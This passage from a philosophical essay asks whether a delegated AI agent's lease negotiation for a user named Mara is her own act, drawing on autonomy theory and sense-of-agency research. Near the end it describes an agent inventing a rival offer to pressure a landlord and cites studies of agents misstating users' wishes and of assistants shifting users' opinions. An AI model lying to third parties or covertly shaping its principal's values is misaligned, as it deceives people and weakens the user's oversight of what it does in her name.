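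Carter and Palermos compare two people who download the same malicious program onto their laptops. One has just bought her laptop, while the other has spent years arranging his folders, shortcuts and settings around the way he works. They argue that only he is the victim of an assault, because only he and his laptop form a single system. An obvious objection is that he can buy a new laptop and restore his files. They reply that by this reasoning, once bionic limbs worked as well as natural ones, an attack in which someone lost her arm would count only as property damage. They concede that for now a backup may remove the worry about hardware, but then the attacks that matter are those on the backup and on people's online accounts. Companies that hold such accounts might therefore owe their users much more than they now accept.

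Carter and Palermos say the argument deserves serious consideration but don't endorse it. They discuss *Riley v. California*, a 2014 case in which the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man whose phone the police had searched without a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might think phones were part of human anatomy. But the Court could protect phones without deciding that they were parts of people. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, raises the related concern that rethinking mental and personal integrity in this way could lead people to treat different things as more alike than they are.

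The idea would also protect Mara unevenly. Carter and Palermos require continuous feedback between a person and a device, which excludes phone numbers merely stored in it. A landlord who sabotaged the agent while she was drafting an offer with it might be assaulting her. If he changed the end date of her lease in her files from May to June, he would only be altering a stored fact, even though the false date could make her lose the flat.

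## Endorsing what the agent does

Even if no part of Mara is on her provider's servers, she might still make the longer lease her own by endorsing it. A manager who reads and signs a letter her secretary drafted makes it her letter, although she chose none of the words. People can give this kind of practical endorsement to a motive, a policy or an act.

Otto can trust his notebook without endorsing what it records. If he read in it "I lose my temper with my brother every Christmas", he could accept that as readily as the museum's address and still wish he behaved differently. Likewise, a principal could trust an agent as much as Otto trusts his notebook and still disown some of what it does.

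### Frankfurt on wanting a motive to win

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that a motive is someone's own if she wants it to be the one that moves her. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants to be moved by his desire to stop. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that such an addict can meaningfully blame "a force other than his own" when he gives in. A willing addict is glad to be moved by his craving. Frankfurt also describes a wanton, who has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one prevails.

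Mara's agent has learned her habit of taking the cheapest option. She may still have the habit but wish that price mattered less to her. If so, when the agent chooses the lower rent again, it acts on a desire she has but doesn't want to be moved by. In effect, it treats her as a wanton, because it has learned what she usually does but not what she thinks of it. If she is instead glad to be thrifty, she endorses the motive for the trade, even though she never thought of the trade itself. She might still consider this discount too small.

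Critics ask why a desire about a desire should settle what Mara stands for, since she could also doubt that desire, and then the next one up. Frankfurt appealed first to decisive commitments and later to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Gary Watson appealed instead to what a person judges to be valuable, an answer Mitchell-Yellin (2014) defends in *In Defense of the Platonic Model*.

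Satisfaction is an easy condition for busy people with agents to meet. If Mara never opens the lease, she will feel no resistance to it, but only because she doesn't know what it says. Her satisfaction should count as endorsement only if she has some grasp of what the agent did and why.

Mara might also approve in one way but not in another. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that endorsement takes two distinct forms, both of which contribute to autonomy. For example, Mara could judge that the saving is a good reason to stay and still feel alienated from the penny-pinching side of herself that finds it so attractive.

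### Bratman on plans and policies

Michael Bratman locates a person's own point of view in her plans and policies. Plans usually start out incomplete. Someone who decides in January to visit Lisbon in May can choose a flight later, as long as it fits the plan. A policy covers many occasions, and it can be about which considerations to take seriously. A man with a bad temper might resolve never to treat his wish for revenge as a reason to act. Bratman thinks such policies can represent a person's point of view because they keep her thinking and conduct coherent over time.

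This account suits delegation better than Frankfurt's because an agent's main job is to fill gaps in plans. Mara planned to renew her lease but left the length open. The longer term fits if she has a policy of putting savings first until she has paid off her debts. But if she plans to apply for jobs in other cities next spring, the longer term conflicts with that plan, whether or not the agent knew.

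But a one-year lease at the old rent might have suited her plans equally well. When several leases suit her plans, we can conclude that the one she got is acceptable by her own standards, but not that she preferred it to the others.

### Christman and Mele on where the attitude came from

Frankfurt thought it made no difference how a person came to identify with a motive. Alfred Mele uses a story about two philosophers, Ann and Beth, to argue that it does. Ann works twelve hours a day because she came to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean, who wants more publications, secretly has Beth brainwashed overnight so that her values match Ann's. The next morning Beth works like Ann, loves it, and approves of her own devotion when she reflects on it. Mele denies that her new values are autonomous, because the brainwashers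 bypassed her ability to assess and control what she values.

John Christman offered another historical test. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention, provided nothing interfered with her ability to reflect.

Suppose Mara disliked long leases two years ago but likes them now. If she changed her mind after two miserable moves, neither Mele nor Christman would object. If her agent had spent months passing on only stories about tenants who lost their flats when short leases ended, Christman would ask whether she would have put up with this had she noticed. Mele's worry applies less clearly, because Mara could read the stories and disagree with them, which Beth could not do while she slept. But Mara had no chance to assess the stories the agent left out.

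### Approval before and after the act

On any of these accounts, it matters when Mara approves and what she knows at the time. If she tells the agent beforehand to accept a two-year term for a 5% discount, she has considered that trade itself, so her approval covers it about as fully as approval can. But it covers nothing else, so the agent has to ask her if the landlord instead offers a bigger flat upstairs for the same rent.

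A standing policy like "Keep my housing costs down, but don't move me further from work" covers even offers that Mara has never imagined, because it picks them out by description. But the same description also covers things she would never accept. For example, the agent could keep her costs down by finding her a lodger. And if the policy doesn't address something, such as how long she commits herself for, she hasn't approved whatever the agent chooses there.

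Iason Gabriel and colleagues propose that, in such gaps, an assistant should avoid strategies that would surprise its user and ask permission before acting for her in a new way. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses this rule. Under it, Mara's agent would have brought her the longer term as a suggestion. The rule is sensible, but it turns the unforeseen option back into a specific request, so Mara loses some of the convenience she delegated for.

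Mara can approve any option after the fact (lawyers call this ratification), because by then she has seen what the agent found. But her approval can't make her the one who chose it at the time. If she can't get out of the lease, she also decides nothing by approving it, and is closer to making the best of things. Her approval would be a real choice if she had a week to cancel. The lease may even cause her approval. Schiller and colleagues cite research suggesting that behaviour shapes preferences as well as the other way round, so a year in the flat may convince her that she always wanted to stay.

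People are also generous when they approve finished work. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their views on political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version from a writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed the AI version only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

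Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped. Most writers had said they did not want to come across as more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 different writers, warnings about such effects didn't change how often people edited the text or how often they preferred it.

The writers weren't necessarily confused. They also got the clearer paragraphs they wanted, and may have thought the trade-off worthwhile. But people can approve a package without approving everything in it. Mara could be happy with her lease because of the rent and still dislike the longer term. When Röttger and colleagues trained models to distort people's opinions less, users accepted the results less often. A provider that judged its agent by how often people approved its choices might therefore end up with a less faithful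 agent.

### Initiatives that the agent takes first

So far Mara has had a view, and the agent's choice either matched it or didn't. Schiller and colleagues worry about what they call interception, where an assistant predicts what someone will want and supplies a plan, or carries it out, before that person has formed a view or taken any initiative. They ask whether the person can fully own such an act in Frankfurt's sense, even if the prediction was accurate.

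The agent might notice in March that Mara's lease ends in May and send her a good draft renewal, which she approves. Without the draft, she might have spent an evening in April wondering whether she still wanted to live in that city. She has endorsed the renewal without considering that question. Schiller and colleagues also fear that assistants that learn to keep people predictable could make it harder for them to realize that they want something different.

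They offer this as a philosophical warning, not an experimental finding. In *Reactive Writers*, however, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) observed something similar at the level of single sentences. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an assistant that suggested text after a pause of about two seconds. The suggestions often arrived while the writers were still working out what to say, and the writers began to ask whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

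Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment. Writers who used AI took about 31% of their text from it on average but saved only about 7.5% of their time, probably because judging its suggestions took so long. Those with a critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. The writers in the interviews nevertheless felt in control because they could reject or change anything the assistant suggested, though they could not choose which ideas it suggested.

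### Evidence that AI changes what people think

If an agent can supply the question, it may also change the standards its principal uses to judge the answer. Mara's approval would then be partly the agent's doing. Researchers have mostly studied this with writing aids and chatbots, not agents that act for people.

The sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed came from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on how social media affects society. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant the researchers had set to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards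 that they held the same opinion.

In March 2026, a team including Mor Naaman published two further experiments with more than 2,500 people, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions, including those who accepted none, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those who got help from the AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

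The researchers made these assistants take sides, which a provider might not do. But an assistant can influence people without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with AI moved opinions by 0.37 points on average when the AI had no side to argue, and by 0.96 points when it argued the more effective of two assigned positions.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) is the study closest to how Mara might talk to her agent. In it, 200 American adults wrote advice on other people's real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. Afterwards, those who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests, such as success, relative to their concern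 for others. The difference was small to medium, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, and its direction was much the same for all three models. The difference had almost vanished by the next task.

That is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about an agent that asks for approval at the end of one, when the shift is largest. Some effects also last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot designed to change moral judgments changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats about something else had no effect.

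Using AI can also make people more willing to use it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The preference for AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned to personal conversations and barely changed among those assigned to impersonal ones. Participants may simply have found that ChatGPT was better at this than they had expected. But if Mara likewise comes to like her agent more as she uses it, her approval of what it does is not an independent check on it.

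### Friends and teachers

Someone might reply that nobody forms their values alone. Schiller and colleagues themselves hold that people become who they are through their parents, friends, partners and teachers. If Mara learned to value a settled home from her grandmother, the value would be hers, and it seems arbitrary to deny that it is hers if she learned it from her agent instead.

The reply is right that an outside origin doesn't disqualify a value. But Mara's grandmother was one influence among many, and some of the others wanted her to travel. Mara also knew what her grandmother was like and could allow for it. Schiller and colleagues point out that an AI assistant, unlike a human one, doesn't speak from a position of its own in the world. This may make its leanings harder to recognize, which would fit the finding that many people judged biased suggestions to be balanced.

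The agent also has a different role from her grandmother, who did not sign leases for her and then ask whether she was pleased. We would also be suspicious of a friend who shaped Mara's standards and then signed a lease for her, especially if he earned a commission. So the objection applies to any person or machine that both shapes someone's standards and needs her approval. Mara could reduce the problem by keeping the two jobs apart, for example by discussing with friends where she wants to live and leaving the agent to find the flat.

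### Approval that survives the facts

One proposal in the spirit of Christman's test would allow influence from any source, and would count Mara's endorsement if she would keep it knowing fully how it arose. If she learned about the stories her agent had selected and still wanted the long lease, the endorsement would be her own.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports something like this test in the e-book experiments described earlier. When a chatbot promoted certain books, 61.2% of participants picked one of them, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page. Between 30% and 39%, depending on the version of the experiment, then kept their book instead of taking a dollar. The researchers next revealed what they had been doing and which books they had promoted, then let people choose again. In the versions with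 active persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points.

Most of the choices therefore survived, but this doesn't show that the chatbot hadn't influenced them. Some people had picked a book that nobody was promoting. The chatbots also seem to have influenced people largely by criticizing the other books or describing them dully. Learning that a book was sponsored doesn't tell a reader what was good about the ones she passed over. For Mara, full knowledge would have to include knowing about the flats that her agent never showed her.

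The test can also fail in the other direction, since some participants may have given up a book they would have enjoyed because they resented the trick. Warnings given beforehand have had mixed results. In the e-book study, a warning and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the share of participants who chose promoted books, and 55.5% still did. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before a conversation helped people resist persuasion by a model.

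Beth's case is a worse problem for the proposal. If someone told her everything about the brainwashing, she might still endorse her new values and even be grateful to the dean, because she would be judging by the values he had given her. Mele would still deny that those values were hers. Requiring that the old Beth would have agreed to the process would give people's past selves a veto over ordinary growth. A teenager who hates opera would refuse to become someone who loves it, but we don't think less of that love if it develops later.

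A better test than Mara's present or past values alone is whether her approval holds up when the agent's influence is weaker. A shift like the one Rahman and colleagues found should fade within a few days, so she could wait that long before approving anything important. She could also hear from people who want different things for her. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a similar standard for political opinions, comparing the changes that AI models cause with those in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue after receiving balanced information.

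Neither step would do much about a preference that the agent had built up over years. For that, Mara would need a record of what she wanted before she had an agent, and her files are a poor place to keep it because the agent curates them. She could use a paper notebook like Otto's to write down how much she values being free to move, and why. If she later disagreed with the entry, she would at least know that she had changed her mind, and could ask herself what had changed it.

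## How automated and delegated action feels

Mara could approve of her lease and still feel that it had happened to her. Psychologists call the experience of causing something by one's own action the sense of agency. People usually don't notice this experience. Someone who presses a light switch doesn't think about having turned on the light, but she would notice if the light came on before she touched the switch.

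Defenders of extension sometimes rely on how acting feels to the person. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, for example, hold that a machine's contributions count as part of what a person intentionally produces only if she keeps some sense of being the author. Researchers can test experimentally when people have that sense and whether it matches what they did.

### Two ways to measure the sense of agency

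The most obvious way to measure how much control people feel is to ask them, after a task, to rate how much control they had or how far they caused the result. These ratings record a judgement made after the event, and people may give the answer they think they ought to give. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) adds that people who notice several conditions in an experiment tend to rate them differently, even if they felt the same in all of them.

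The other method uses an illusion about time. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, the press seems to come later than it did and the tone earlier, an effect they called intentional binding. In the original procedure, people watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds and reported where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. The researchers compared these reports with ones given when the key press caused no tone or when people heard a tone they hadn't caused. When the researchers used magnetic brain stimulation to make people move, the movement and the tone seemed further apart than they were, which suggests that perceived timing depends on whether people act themselves.

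Most studies of automation and delegation use a simpler version called interval estimation, in which people say how long the gap lasted. If a tone follows a key press by 500 milliseconds and someone estimates 440, she has underestimated the gap by 60 milliseconds. Few people are good at judging milliseconds, so researchers compare many estimates across conditions. They take shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger immediate feeling of agency. This method can't show whether the press seemed late or the tone seemed early, but it is quicker and works with more complicated tasks.

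### Whether binding measures agency or only causation

Someone who presses a key and hears a tone has acted intentionally, but she also believes that the press caused the tone. That belief alone might shorten the gap she perceives between them. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024) describes a study in which the effect disappeared when people came to believe that the two events were not causally connected. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* (2020) treats causation as necessary and sufficient for the effect in adults. The result with magnetic stimulation fits this view, since people have no reason to think that a twitch produced by a magnet caused a tone.

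Intention may still add to binding. In some studies, adults showed more binding for their own actions than for actions they watched, though others found no difference. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that any effect of intention is rather small. Binding can also differ from what people report about themselves. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) found no correlation between people's binding and their answers to a questionnaire about their sense of agency. A virtual-reality experiment in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) found no binding, and at the longer delays passive movements shortened the perceived gap more than active ones did.

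*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) shows how much the two measures can differ. In the study, 46 students worked in pairs, using motorized arms to guide a cursor to one of two virtual buttons. Pressing a button caused a tone after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds. Each student sometimes controlled the cursor alone, sometimes shared control with their partner, and sometimes shared it with a computer that picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand towards it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated their agency at 2.57 on average when they acted alone, 0.24 with a partner and −2.24 with the computer.

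But their estimates of the delay did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A student whose hand the machine had dragged to the button knew that she wasn't in control, but the tone seemed to follow about as quickly as when she had acted alone. Among the human pairs, students who felt that they had pressed the shared button intentionally gave shorter estimates, relative to their own estimates when alone, than students who didn't. These students also tended to lead the movement. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mostly reflects how well people can predict the results of their movements.

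If they are right, a short estimate doesn't by itself show that someone felt like the author of an event. We also need to know whether she could have perceived the causal connection equally well without feeling that way.

### Help from a machine

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in an aircraft simulator. Thirteen people watched over a plane and changed its heading whenever another plane appeared in its path. Software always detected the conflict, but the researchers varied what happened next:

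| Level of automation | Who chooses the heading | Who sets it | Who presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Low to middle | Software | Person | Person |
| Middle to high | Software | Software | Person |
| Highest | Software | Software | Software |

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, the person received a message about whether the manoeuvre had worked. With each increase in automation, people judged the delay to be longer and rated themselves as less of a cause. The two measures were closely correlated. At the shortest delay, however, automation did not significantly affect their estimates of its length.

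At every level except the highest, participants pressed the same button and then waited for the same kind of message, but they felt less agency when the software had chosen the heading. If Mara only pressed "approve" on terms her agent had worked out, she would probably also feel less like their author than if she had worked them out herself. However, the group was small, and each person gave only one rating for each level.

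*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Coyle and other colleagues varied how much a computer assisted people. A little assistance supported people's sense of agency, but a lot reduced it, even when the computer helped them reach their goals.

Other experiments have found that help increases the sense of agency. Wen and colleagues describe a game in which players moved a dot to a goal using controls that responded with a delay. In one version, the computer ignored incorrect commands. Players rated their control more highly in that version, although the computer carried out fewer of their commands. Another team found the same effect when players knew about the help. Presumably the players cared more about getting the dot to the goal than about having each key press take effect.

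Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the point at which help becomes too much. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Unknown to them, software reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. At 90% automation, someone whose actual error was 50 pixels would see the cursor 5 pixels off.

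The more the software helped, the better people thought they had performed. But their ratings of control were significantly higher than under manual control only when the software removed 33% of the error. The ratings were about the same when it removed between 66% and 90%, and lower when it removed 95% or all of it. Ueda and colleagues suggest that people compare what they see with what they expected their own movements to produce, and stop taking credit when the mismatch becomes obvious. So people can do a small part of a task and still feel in control of it. However, the participants moved the joystick the whole time, whereas Mara does nothing while her agent bargains.

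The kind of help may matter as much as the amount. Wen and colleagues describe a system for operating a construction machine remotely. Operators felt about as much in control as they did without help when the system blended an ideal path with their own movements, but their sense of agency fell sharply when it assisted them towards the goal instead of along the path. An agent that reworks Mara's draft offer as she writes it is more like the first kind of help, while one that goes off to find a good deal is more like the second.

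Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, found that people had a weaker sense of agency with a more reliable machine, at least as measured by binding. People had to work out which way a cloud of dots was moving and press a key to avoid it. On some trials they chose the key themselves, and on others they had to follow the computer's choice. The 34 people included in the analysis underestimated the delay before a sound by 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and by 127 with the most reliable one.

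Vantrepotte and colleagues think people put more effort into a task when they can't rely on the system. But the same people were more confident in decisions they made with the reliable system, and found it more useful. If the system didn't display its confidence level, they showed more binding when it chose for them than when they chose freely. It is hard to believe they felt more agency when they had no choice, so this result is another reason not to treat binding as a simple measure of agency.

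A designer can also increase the sense of agency without giving anyone more control. According to *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (2022), people feel more in control of an automated object if it also responds to their actions in a way unrelated to the task. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) observe that illusions of control are common when people work with automated systems. They note that these illusions can keep an operator attentive, but that creating them on purpose raises obvious ethical questions. If Mara's provider let her choose how friendly the agent's messages to the landlord sound, she might feel more in charge of the bargaining, even if the tone had no effect on the lease.

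### Acting through other people

People can feel some control over movements that someone else makes. In a 2004 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, a participant wore a smock and kept her arms at her sides while an experimenter stood behind her and reached forward through the sleeves. Participants reported feeling some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard each movement described just before it happened.

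In another experiment, Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had two people move a computer mouse together, and either could stop the cursor. When the other person stopped it, people often said they had stopped it themselves, provided they had just heard the name of the object it stopped on. Having a thought just before a matching event seems to be enough to make people feel they caused the event.

Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall found that the immediate feeling and the later judgement can differ. Two people each rested a finger on one end of a keyboard's space bar. Either could press first, and the other then joined in. The press caused a tone. Both people showed binding regardless of who had started, but only the person who had started said she was responsible for the tone. When a computer replaced the partner, Obhi and Hall did not find the same binding, but people still judged that they had caused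 the tone if the researchers told them they had.

Mara and her agent, however, act in turn rather than pressing a key together. She gives an instruction, the agent acts on it, and its action has a result. Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) studied a similar sequence in *Action and perception in social contexts*. A leader pressed a key that caused a tone, and a follower pressed another key as soon as she heard it. Leaders judged the gap between the tone and the follower's press to be shorter than followers did, so they seemed to experience the follower's action partly as an effect of their own.

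In another experiment, the follower's press also caused a tone. Leaders and followers didn't differ in how they judged the gap before this final tone, and neither showed any sign of binding for it. Pfister and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including that the final tone came too long after the leader's press, with other events in between. They also caution that leaders could choose when to begin while followers could only react, which may have contributed to the leaders' binding for the follower's action. In Mara's case, the final tone corresponds to the lease.

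A leader has little to feel responsible for when a key press only produces a tone. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) raised the stakes by using painful electric shocks. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent decided whether to press the key that gave the victim a shock, while the commander watched. In the other, the commander decided and the agent had to obey. Whoever decided on a shock earned five cents for it, as did an agent who was ordered to give one. A tone followed each key press, and both the agent and the commander estimated the delay.

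| Role | Average estimate of the delay | Rated responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who chose freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent who followed orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander who gave orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander who only watched | 475 ms | Not reported |

The commanders rated themselves about as responsible as the agents who chose freely, but they showed no more binding when giving orders than when watching. They had spoken their orders without touching a key, which might explain the result. Caspar and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which commanders gave orders by pressing a key and estimated the time from their own press to the tone. The commanders still showed no more binding when the agent had to obey than when she was free to refuse. They rated their responsibility at 90% when she had to obey and 42% when she could refuse.

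Caspar and colleagues suspect the commanders gave high ratings because they knew they should feel responsible. But the commanders had decided on the shocks, so they may just have been reporting the facts. People may also use a delegate as a "moral shield" for acts they would not carry out themselves, but that question is more about blame than feeling.

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, compared people who decided which orders to give with people who only passed on the experimenter's orders. Binding did not differ between the two roles, whether a human or a robot carried out the orders. As far as binding can measure agency, people who made the decision felt no more of it than people who relayed the decision.

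### Telling a computer what to do

Didion and colleagues come closest to Mara's situation, because they studied people who gave an instruction to a computer that then acted on it. In the first of their two online experiments, which had 35 people in its final analysis, a participant pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. Sometimes the participant pressed an arrow key and the computer followed her choice, and other times she pressed the space bar and it picked a direction at random.

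People showed binding between their key press and the beep, but no reliable binding between the beep and the computer's voice. They judged the gap between the voice and the movement to be longer than expected. Whether they had chosen the direction made no difference. Didion and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this design: the computer responded to a beep rather than directly to the person, and nobody had any reason to care where the square went.

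They corrected both problems in a game. They replaced the square with a ghost that moved left or right, and each move won or lost ten points. They also removed the beep, so the computer's voice now directly followed the key press. As before, players either gave a specific instruction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar and left the direction to chance. When players could choose, they picked the direction that won points 99% of the time. After every 18 rounds, they also rated how much they had caused the ghost's last movement, from 0 to 4.

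Among the 47 people in the analysis, the gap between the key press and the computer's voice showed binding of about 42 milliseconds, but the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement showed none. The type of instruction again had no significant effect on these estimates, but it had a large effect on the ratings. Players who had given a specific instruction and won points mostly judged that they had caused the movement. Players who had pressed the space bar mostly judged that they had not, whether they won or lost.

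The figure of 42 milliseconds shows only that the wait for the computer's answer seemed short compared with the wait for the movement, not that the answer seemed to come 42 milliseconds sooner than it did. People tend to underestimate long intervals more than short ones, so Didion and colleagues first worked out the error to expect at each length, then measured how far each estimate departed from it. These departures average roughly zero over the whole experiment, so if one wait comes out short, the other will tend to come out long. Didion and colleagues do report that the uncorrected errors in the earlier experiment formed a similar pattern.

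The two gaps also begin differently, one with the player's own key press and the other with the computer's voice. The experiment had no condition in which people only watched the computer speak and the ghost move, so we can't tell whether giving the instruction changed how the second gap felt. Players also showed as much binding when they pressed the space bar, which gave them no say over the direction, so their estimates may reflect only that the press made the computer speak.

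The ratings are easier to interpret. An arrow key determined where the ghost went and the space bar did not, so the players' judgements were correct. They didn't take credit for points they had won by luck. If Mara told her agent to offer another year at the old rent, she would probably judge, correctly, that she had brought about the lease.

"Renew my lease" is harder to classify. It leaves the terms open, as the space bar left the direction open, but a good agent would choose them using what it knows about Mara, not at random. Researchers could study this case by adding a version of the game in which the space bar always wins points because the computer knows what the player wants. If players then judged that they had caused the movement, people could feel like authors without giving a specific instruction, as long as the computer reliably served their aims. If they didn't, Mara might never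 feel that she had made the trade, however well it suited her.

Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility for what a computer does can't rely on an immediate feeling. They recommend designs that encourage people to reflect, and suggest that some "friction", such as a pause before an instruction takes effect, could help. The pause would give Mara a larger part in the decision only if she could still change the terms.

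### Words that feel like one's own

With text, people can quite easily come to feel like authors. For example, the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control even though an assistant was influencing their ideas.

Wegner's experiments may help to explain this. People felt some control over the borrowed arms when they heard about a movement just before it happened. A writer is in a similar position when she sees a sentence that matches what she was just thinking about social media. An assistant that knows her well can produce such matches more often. Her feeling of authorship would then show that the sentence fitted her thoughts, but not that she had produced it.

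Memory could make the mistake worse. The people who shared a computer mouse took credit for the other person's action almost immediately. After a year in her flat, Mara might well remember the longer term as her own idea, especially if she had been thinking about staying when the agent told her about it. She could correct the mistake by checking the agent's record of the bargaining, but people don't usually check a memory that seems clear.

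### What researchers have not yet tested

Didion and colleagues say their results may not apply to more meaningful interactions, such as those with personal agents. Their players gave simple instructions to a computer that had no information about them, and saw the result within about a second. An agent like Mara's has years of her conversations, interprets vague requests, and may take hours to return a result that affects her for years.

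These differences could strengthen or weaken her sense of agency. Long familiarity might make the agent's actions so predictable that they feel like her own, as practised movements do. It might also lead her to give shorter instructions, and the players who gave the least specific instructions felt least like authors. She might even stop noticing what the agent does and so have no particular feeling about it.

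Researchers can't use binding to settle this, because it works only over short periods. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues cite research suggesting that changes in the sense of agency no longer affect people's time estimates when the result comes more than four seconds after the action. To study a lease negotiation that takes an afternoon, researchers would have to rely on ratings and interviews, despite their weaknesses.

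Researchers could give people agents for a year and regularly ask how much they felt they had caused particular results. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of success, they could compare an agent that has a long record of its user with a new one that reaches the same results. They could also secretly replace some of the agent's choices with choices made for a stranger, and see whether users felt any less that they had caused the results. If the feeling didn't weaken, it would be a poor guide to whether the agent was acting on the user's wishes.

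### Feeling like the author and being the author

Even good results from such a study wouldn't tell us whether Mara's agent was part of her. The participants in Wegner's experiment felt some control over another person's arms, which they had no way of moving. Wen and colleagues describe people who steered a humanlike robot hand with brain signals and felt both that they were moving it and that it belonged to their bodies. Only the people with the robot hand had control, so we can't use the feeling to tell the two cases apart, just as we couldn't with the rubber hand.

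Something can also be part of a person without giving her this feeling. When a magnetic pulse makes someone's arm twitch, she doesn't feel that she moved it, but it is still her arm. Didion and colleagues mention that people with severe mental illness can feel detached from their own thoughts, and we don't conclude that the thoughts are someone else's. In the original example of extension, Inga doesn't usually feel that she is making herself remember the museum's address, so Otto doesn't need to feel anything special about his notebook for it to hold his belief.

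Even if this is true of beliefs, an action might be a person's own only if she experiences it as coming from herself. That requirement is most plausible for the decision and much less plausible for everything that carries it out. The commanders in Caspar's experiments decided on the shocks, whether or not they immediately felt that they were causing them. Likewise, if Mara decides on a two-year lease and tells her agent to sign it, the decision can be hers even if she feels nothing when the agent signs.

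Mara's considered judgement is better evidence than her immediate feeling, but only because it can draw on facts about what happened. The players who used the arrow keys were right that they had moved the ghost, but anyone who knew what the keys did could have known this without playing. If Mara read through the bargaining and found that her agent had ignored her reasons, she would have good grounds to think the trade wasn't hers, even if it still felt like her idea.

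## Authorship, credit and blame for what the agent does

Suppose Mara reads through the bargaining after her agent has signed the lease, and finds a lie. Her agent had told the landlord's agent that she had an offer of another flat nearby and would accept it on Friday unless the rent came down. Nobody had offered her a flat. The landlord then lowered the rent.

If the agent is part of what acts when Mara acts, Mara seems to have lied to her landlord. If it is her representative, the representative lied, and she has to answer for the lie as she might for a human negotiator's. Or perhaps no one fully answers for the lie, because Mara didn't know about the message, the engineers who trained the model never thought about her landlord, and software can't apologize or pay damages.

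Agents that bargain for people sometimes mislead the other side. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between language models, over things like the price of a used car. In some, one agent could consult a user, played by another model. Agents with a user presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand in 17.35% of runs, compared with 2.92% for agents without one. One user described a price as a strong target, not a hard minimum, but the agent told the other side the price was non-negotiable. More rarely, agents threatened to turn to other buyers who didn't exist. These tactics hardly improved the deals.

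The comparison shows that an agent can misstate what its user wants even after she has explained it. It doesn't isolate the effect of having a user, because the agents without one had the user's preferences written in their instructions, while the others had to ask.

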